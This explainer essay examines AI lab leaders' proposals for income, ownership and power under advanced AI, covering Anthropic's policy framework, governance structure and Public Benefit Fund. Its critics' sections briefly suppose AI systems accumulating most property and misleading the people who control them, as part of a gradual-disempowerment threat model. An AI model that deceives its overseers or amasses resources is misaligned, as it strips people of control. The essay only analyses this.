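He thinks AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the businesses that build on AI could earn that much and be worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. In *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, Oreskovic (2026) reported that Anthropic's stock market listing in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, a twentieth of that.

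### Ways to buy time

To address job losses, Amodei first wants better data. He also wants AI companies to steer their customers towards doing more with the same staff, rather than doing the same work with fewer people. Employers could move people to other roles, and in a much richer economy they might keep paying employees who no longer produced anything of economic value. He thinks wealthy people are obliged to give money away, but that a problem this large will ultimately need government action, probably progressive taxes, which could target AI companies in particular.

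Most of these measures depend on companies or rich people choosing to help. Taxes do not, but a government controlled by the very rich might never pass them. Amodei warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". That warning works only while the public can still force a tax on them. If he is right about economic leverage, this is a strong reason to pass the tax before people lose their jobs.

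Amodei thinks taxes and philanthropy would also help with concentrated power. He wants AI companies to argue for good policy whichever party is in office. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the government over regulation and chip exports, and he says its valuation still rose more than sixfold in a year.

Amodei calls his measures against job loss "ways to buy time", and critics say buying time is not a plan. He expects AI will eventually do everything, and hopes that by then people can use AI to redesign markets so they work for everyone.

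### *Policy on the AI Exponential*

Amodei made more detailed proposals in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic released an economic framework and a proposed law on testing AI models at the same time. Amodei distinguishes providing for people from meeting their need for "meaning, purpose, and agency", and considers that need ultimately more important. He thinks policy can't address it directly and that society as a whole must work out how to meet it.

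The framework deals mostly with income. If unemployment is around 5%, Anthropic would make more people eligible for government-backed investment accounts and let those accounts, which can now hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. It would also fund training, loosen occupational licensing and reward firms that keep their workers. At 10%, it would prioritize larger unemployment benefits, with help for particular industries and for people who can't meet basic needs. The government might also pay firms to replace workers more gradually. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labour's share of national income, because people might keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

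One measure for the 5% case is wage insurance, which Amodei describes as the government paying workers the difference between their old salary and a lower new one. Someone who went from $70,000 to $50,000 would receive $20,000, which would encourage them to start a new career instead of waiting for the old one to come back. Wage insurance helps only if there is another job to take. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would fall back on tax-funded income support such as UBI. Anthropic also promised $350 million of its own money, with $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for fellowships for people early in their careers.

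Amodei's proposals on civil liberties have more to do with power. Fully autonomous weapons might obey an unlawful order that soldiers would refuse, so he wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch them off, and he would ban their use inside the country. He would also stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. If the government obeyed these rules, they would replace some of the protection that people now provide by refusing to cooperate.

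He also proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This could make trials and regulatory disputes fairer. The right would cover only people facing such action, so it would not help someone who wanted to campaign for higher benefits or challenge an AI company.

### The founders' pledges and the public benefit fund

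Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Those shares were worth about $20 billion at the $83 price Anthropic (2026) set on 18 November, so each founder would keep about $4 billion worth. Staff have also pledged shares, and the company has promised to match their donations.

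On 18 October, Anthropic announced a separate Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and said its board could add 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. If those increases compound and the board approves every addition, the fund would hold 19% by the time the company is worth twenty times the baseline. Anthropic suggested that the fund might give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people, and mentioned workers harmed by AI as one concern. Together with earlier pledges, the fund would bring the shares promised for the public good to roughly 20%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

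Anthropic appears to have gone ahead with the fund. By 26 October, Lichtenberg reported that it had put in 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The shares carry no votes. Anthropic owns the fund outright, whereas OpenAI has proposed a publicly owned one. As of 21 October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Citizens might benefit a great deal from the fund, but they have no legal claim to a payment and no say in who gets one.

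### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has divided control between its founders and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the Trust elects a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders hold the other 49.9%.

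The founders together own only about a tenth of the company, and they can keep their special share even after giving away most of their wealth. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The Trust's power has no end date. The Trust has five seats, one of them vacant, and its members include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

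The main argument for this arrangement is that investors can't force the company to put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic says it designed the Trust so that trustees have no financial interest in the company and can weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law also requires it to consider the people its conduct affects. The arrangement also keeps control from passing to whoever buys the shares the founders give away.

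Critics say Anthropic's structure leaves a few people with a great deal of power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research, but objects that a small group will decide how safe Claude should be and who may use it. The Trust may also be weaker than it looks. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, but noted that a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust. After reading the October filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety.

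Amodei wrote in January that the people leading the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power". The founders have pledged most of their wealth but given up less of their power. The Trust limits them, but the public does not elect the trustees or the founders and can restrain Anthropic only through the law. The regulator Amodei proposed in June could block an AI model only for its risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other dangers. It could not act against a company for becoming too rich or too influential.

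## Would these answers keep people powerful, or only provide for them?

Altman and Amodei would mostly give people money, shares or cheap AI. These would make people better off, but critics ask what people could do if somebody stopped providing them.

### Can people count on a payment?

Rudolf Laine, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that a dividend would last only while the people who control the state and the AI chose to pay it. Citizens can now argue to a government that investing in them will make the country stronger in ten years. Laine thinks that once AI did the work, citizens would have to rely on the benevolence of those in control.

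Companies can change their minds too. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that was to go to its nonprofit arm. In December 2024 it announced a plan to become a for-profit company with a nonprofit attached. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander called the original arrangement about as socially responsible as an AI company could get. He feared that investors would now capture the gains while the public got some money for hospitals. He saw lawsuits and regulators as the main obstacles, so the public had to rely on the law for protection because OpenAI's promise wasn't enough.

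The policy analyst Matt Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, thinks people are overcomplicating this. He accepts nobody can predict what AI will do to things like education, but says well-established social democratic policies can deal with its effects on income. Welfare states already support many people whose labour has little market value. Epoch AI notes that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Automation might make generous benefits easier to defend. According to The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, voters worry that benefits discourage work, a worry that would matter less if the economy didn't need the work.

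These examples are less reassuring because the support mostly depends on other people working. Pensioners used to work, and the workers who fund their pensions expect to receive pensions later. Children will grow up to work, and their parents vote. People disabled from birth are a better comparison, since many countries support them for life without expecting contributions. But even they have relatives and carers whose work the state needs.

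Saudi Arabia is closer to what Laine fears. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used it as an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The government gets most of its wealth from oil, and cousins of the many princes have comfortable make-work jobs but very little room to act politically.

Citizens of a democracy would still have the vote, which doesn't depend on anybody's benevolence. Alexander thinks voters who now reject wealth taxes might well change their minds when faced with immortal, unemployed plutocrats, so he suggests focusing on keeping the government democratic as one option. Duvenaud worries that basic income would itself strain democracy. If people could get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more, many would become full-time activists, and governments would have a reason to weaken their citizens' control.

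A payment is therefore about as safe as the elections that protect it. This is a serious problem for the 87% of people who, by Laine's figures, live outside liberal democracies, and for anyone who relies on a company's generosity. The objection is weaker in a healthy democracy, although no democracy has yet had to function without voters who work.

### Who would own the machines?

Owning assets looks safer than relying on a payment, but most people own very little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (a post expanded in January 2026), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would make inequality extreme unless governments taxed capital heavily.

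Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because tools needed workers to use them. As the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and the workers who used them earned more. This would no longer happen with robots that work without people. Their owners could keep adding robots without running short of workers, and eventually all income would go to whoever owned the capital.

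Americans would start from very unequal positions. On the Gini scale, 0 means everybody has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded shares over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorest half hold around half of their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. Even if everybody saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, Trammell and Patel think the Gini score for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

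Inequality would keep growing if the rich went on saving more and earning more. Suppose rich owners earn 10% a year and save all of it, while everybody else earns 8% and spends a quarter of that, so that their wealth grows by 6%:

1.10 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.038

The ratio between the two fortunes grows by 3.8% a year, so it doubles in about 19 years and is 40 times as large after a century.

A tax like the one Altman proposed in 2021 would take 2.5% of all this wealth each year and share it equally. If people kept what they received, a very small group of rich owners would end up with just under a third of all wealth instead of nearly all of it. If people spent it, the ratio would grow as fast as it did without the tax. Altman's plan let people sell their shares, so a lot would depend on whether they could afford to keep them.

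Trammell and Patel want a tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes, but they expect governments to struggle to collect it. If one country raises its taxes, an investor with equal amounts of capital there and in a second country can send all new investment to the second. At a return of 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At 100% a year, this takes no more than a year. Land can't move, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a land tax couldn't contain inequality by itself.

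This model assumes that AI can replace all labour, that people still own the capital and that governments redistribute little. Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but he doubts them. He sees no reason to expect everyone to respect unlimited property claims when AI systems do all the work. He thinks that if AI systems could legally own property, they would end up with nearly all of it because they would invest better than people. He doesn't object to inequality itself, provided that everyone is rich and the political system is stable.

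Property owners have lost out before. Duvenaud notes that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed the new wealth. Tom Davidson, a researcher who thinks the disempowerment thesis is overstated, expects people to keep the capital. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that owners can let AI invest their money without giving it ownership of the money, and that governments could tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50%. He is probably right that competition alone wouldn't make people hand their assets to AI. But if Mowshowitz is right about property, shares are no safer than cash payments, because both depend on courts that powerful people obey.

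If property rights do hold, it matters what kind of ownership people get. In June 2026 Trammell and his Epoch AI colleague Anson Ho ranked redistribution schemes by how much control over capital they give individuals. Philanthropy gives none. Basic income gives very little, because citizens' only influence over companies is voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state is also a shareholder, so it can influence a company's decisions and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. "Universal basic capital" goes further by giving citizens their own shares, with dividends and possibly votes that don't pass through the state.

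At the far end of the ranking, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a switch to shut it down. Switching off robots would work like a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly. None of the lab leaders' proposals goes nearly as far.

On this scale, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is philanthropy and OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund is a sovereign wealth fund. The fund Altman now favours would give individuals less control than his 2021 plan, which was universal basic capital. But the ranking isn't strict, because a public fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders who never coordinate, and Bernie Sanders's plan relies on this.

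Governments could also give people cash and let them buy their own shares. Trammell and Ho's best argument against this is that concentrated capital could threaten everybody, so a person who keeps some shares also protects other people. Someone short of money has little reason to consider that before selling.

### What is access worth if AI doesn't need the user?

In June 2025 Altman's main answer was to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, responded with the history of chess. For a short time after computers overtook the best players, a human working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Then the humans stopped adding anything. If other work goes the same way, an employer will have no reason to hire a person with a superintelligent assistant, because the assistant will do just as well alone.

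AI could still help people politically, for instance by explaining a bill or organising a campaign. Davidson suggests that many problems with overseeing an automated government might disappear if everybody had an AI representing their political interests. Duvenaud doubts that governments would allow this. They have good reasons to stop AI from helping terrorists, and could extend those restrictions to help with protests, leaving the public with only "hobbled civilian versions".

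Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to think people will still have something to sell. In *What will be scarce?* he argues that automation will make goods cheap, and that people will spend much of what they save on things they value because a human provides them. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and it includes teaching, nursing and hospitality. For example, AI might do all of a doctor's paperwork while patients still pay for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. Spending shifted in a similar way when machines took over farm work, because people can eat only so much and spent their extra income on other things.

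In one of Imas's experiments, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. He also cites Starbucks, which is hiring more baristas after concluding that it had automated its cafés too much. These examples are good evidence that people will pay for human involvement in some things, but weaker evidence about how much of an economy such work could support. Imas says economists lack the data to know.

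Trammell expects only a small share of spending after AGI to go to services performed by people. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian long ago predicting that people would soon have all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell thinks new machine-made goods will have the same effect. Patel added that money would leave the human economy, because baristas would buy things from machines that wouldn't buy coffee in return.

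Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but he thinks it will stay substantial. He says his argument works best for rich countries. If he is right, people would keep part of their leverage along with their wages, though a government that taxed automated companies could withstand a strike by nurses or teachers for much longer than it can now.

Another possibility is to steer AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them. About 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, called in July 2026 for AI that "complements humans", according to Fortune (2026). Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep labour necessary permanently this way. They argue that the ability to cause destruction can also give people power, and that many might have this ability even when nobody needs their work. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a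 virus unless the rich pay, a threat that is illegal today. They think a society could deliberately spread this kind of power, much as people took up exercise when their jobs stopped keeping them fit. People would need enough of it to demand a say in the laws, though hopefully not enough to cause a catastrophe. Kulveit objects that people's share of the capacity for violence would shrink along with their share of the economy, so their threats would stop working.

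### Will people act while they still have leverage?

Brookings distinguishes "brakes," which slow automation to give people more time, from "shifts," which change things such as who shares the wealth AI produces. Much of what Amodei proposes for jobs would give people more time. That time helps only if they use it to secure something that will last after they lose their leverage. Laine thinks they should do this while governments still need them.

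The political scientist Andy Hall doubts that AI companies can secure people's power for them. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), he argues that lasting social contracts come from pressure by the people affected. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal amid sit-down strikes and competition from populists such as Huey Long. Hall compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't started. He thinks the companies would do more good by supplying data on AI use and job losses, so that the public could bargain with better information.

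Hall expects a real backlash only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI, though he admits the threshold is arbitrary. If he is right, people may not organise until many have lost their jobs, and by then they will have less to bargain with. The best time to organise is probably when many workers are frightened but employers still need most of them.

A slow decline might never produce such a moment. Imas told Patel that companies took 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to automate the work of telephone operators, who mostly ended up in worse-paid jobs. Workers who move to worse-paid jobs hardly affect the unemployment rate, which determines when Anthropic's larger measures would begin. However, Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages.

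Davidson is less worried about timing because he thinks people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them respond. That would be a good reason to wait if people's ability to respond stayed the same, but according to the disempowerment thesis, that ability will shrink.

Measures that hand something over early therefore do more to keep people powerful. A government can simply stop making a monthly payment, but to take back shares that people already hold, it would have to confiscate them. Altman's 2021 plan would have handed over most of its shares late, because its tax would reach the full rate only after the economy had grown by half.

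### Culture and the state

Most of the leaders' proposals are about income. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) focuses on financial support because it is "the more tractable of the two problems", but Anthropic acknowledges that financial support isn't sufficient.

Some proposals would limit the state's power. Amodei would restrict autonomous weapons and surveillance, and OpenAI wants legal limits on how governments use AI. Duvenaud points out that anyone attempting a coup today has to win over soldiers, and that people can phone soldiers they know to find out who is in charge. A few administrators who controlled an army of robots would have to persuade hardly anyone, which is why these limits matter. The off switch Amodei proposes for such weapons would help only if the courts actually controlled it.

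Lab leaders say much less about culture. Duvenaud expects people to fight over the views AI systems express, as they have fought over Wikipedia, because ChatGPT's description of a controversy may become the default answer. A dividend would give people no say in those descriptions. Altman suggested in 2022 that the public help write a constitution for AI, which comes closer to giving them a say, but it would need some way to bind the companies.

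Davidson thinks the thesis exaggerates the cultural danger. He argues that AI may produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to consume. Those whose choices harm them will visibly do badly, and others will copy people who are flourishing. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies could all lose control if their AI systems told them the truth. They would be few enough to coordinate and would all have a strong interest in doing so. He guesses that AI that does what it is told is about ten times more likely to leave a few people with extreme power than to disempower everybody.

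Duvenaud responds to this kind of argument by saying that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did with the First World War. Although he once led a team at Anthropic, he criticises basic income and private ownership in general rather than Amodei's or Altman's versions of them.

The disagreement matters less for most people than it seems, because Davidson accepts that owners, executives and officials could gain power at everyone else's expense once the state no longer needs its citizens' labour. The lab leaders' proposals would have to prevent that outcome too.

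### The proposals compared

A government or a company could withdraw nearly everything on offer, though it would find some things harder to take back than others.

| Proposal | What people receive | What power it gives them | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic or "high" income (Musk; Amodei if job losses last) | Regular cash | None beyond their existing vote | Any government that changes the law |
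| American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021) | Cash and company shares every year | Part-ownership, with votes only if the shares carry them | Lawmakers could end new payments but would have to confiscate shares already paid out |
| Universal basic compute (Altman, 2024) | A share of AI computing capacity | The means to run AI for their own purposes | The company running the data centre, unless a court stops it |
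| Cheap or free AI (Altman, 2025; Zuckerberg, 2025–26) | A highly capable assistant | Help with arguing and organising, but little economic leverage if AI works as well without them | AI companies, or a government that restricts what the assistant may do |
| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI, 2026) | Returns on publicly held assets | Indirect influence through the government and the fund's managers | Lawmakers, or companies if their contributions are voluntary |
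| Sanders's fund (2026) | A yearly dividend | A public commission that votes on their behalf | Congress and the president |
| Wage insurance and help to keep jobs (Amodei, 2026) | Compensation for lower pay, or more time in work | Some economic leverage while employers still need them | Lawmakers, or employers once the incentives end |
| Limits on AI weapons and surveillance (Amodei, 2026) | Legal protection from the state | Some replacement for soldiers' ability to refuse orders | A government that repeals the rules or ignores the courts |
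| Public Benefit Fund (Anthropic, 2026) | Possible grants or payments | None | Anthropic |
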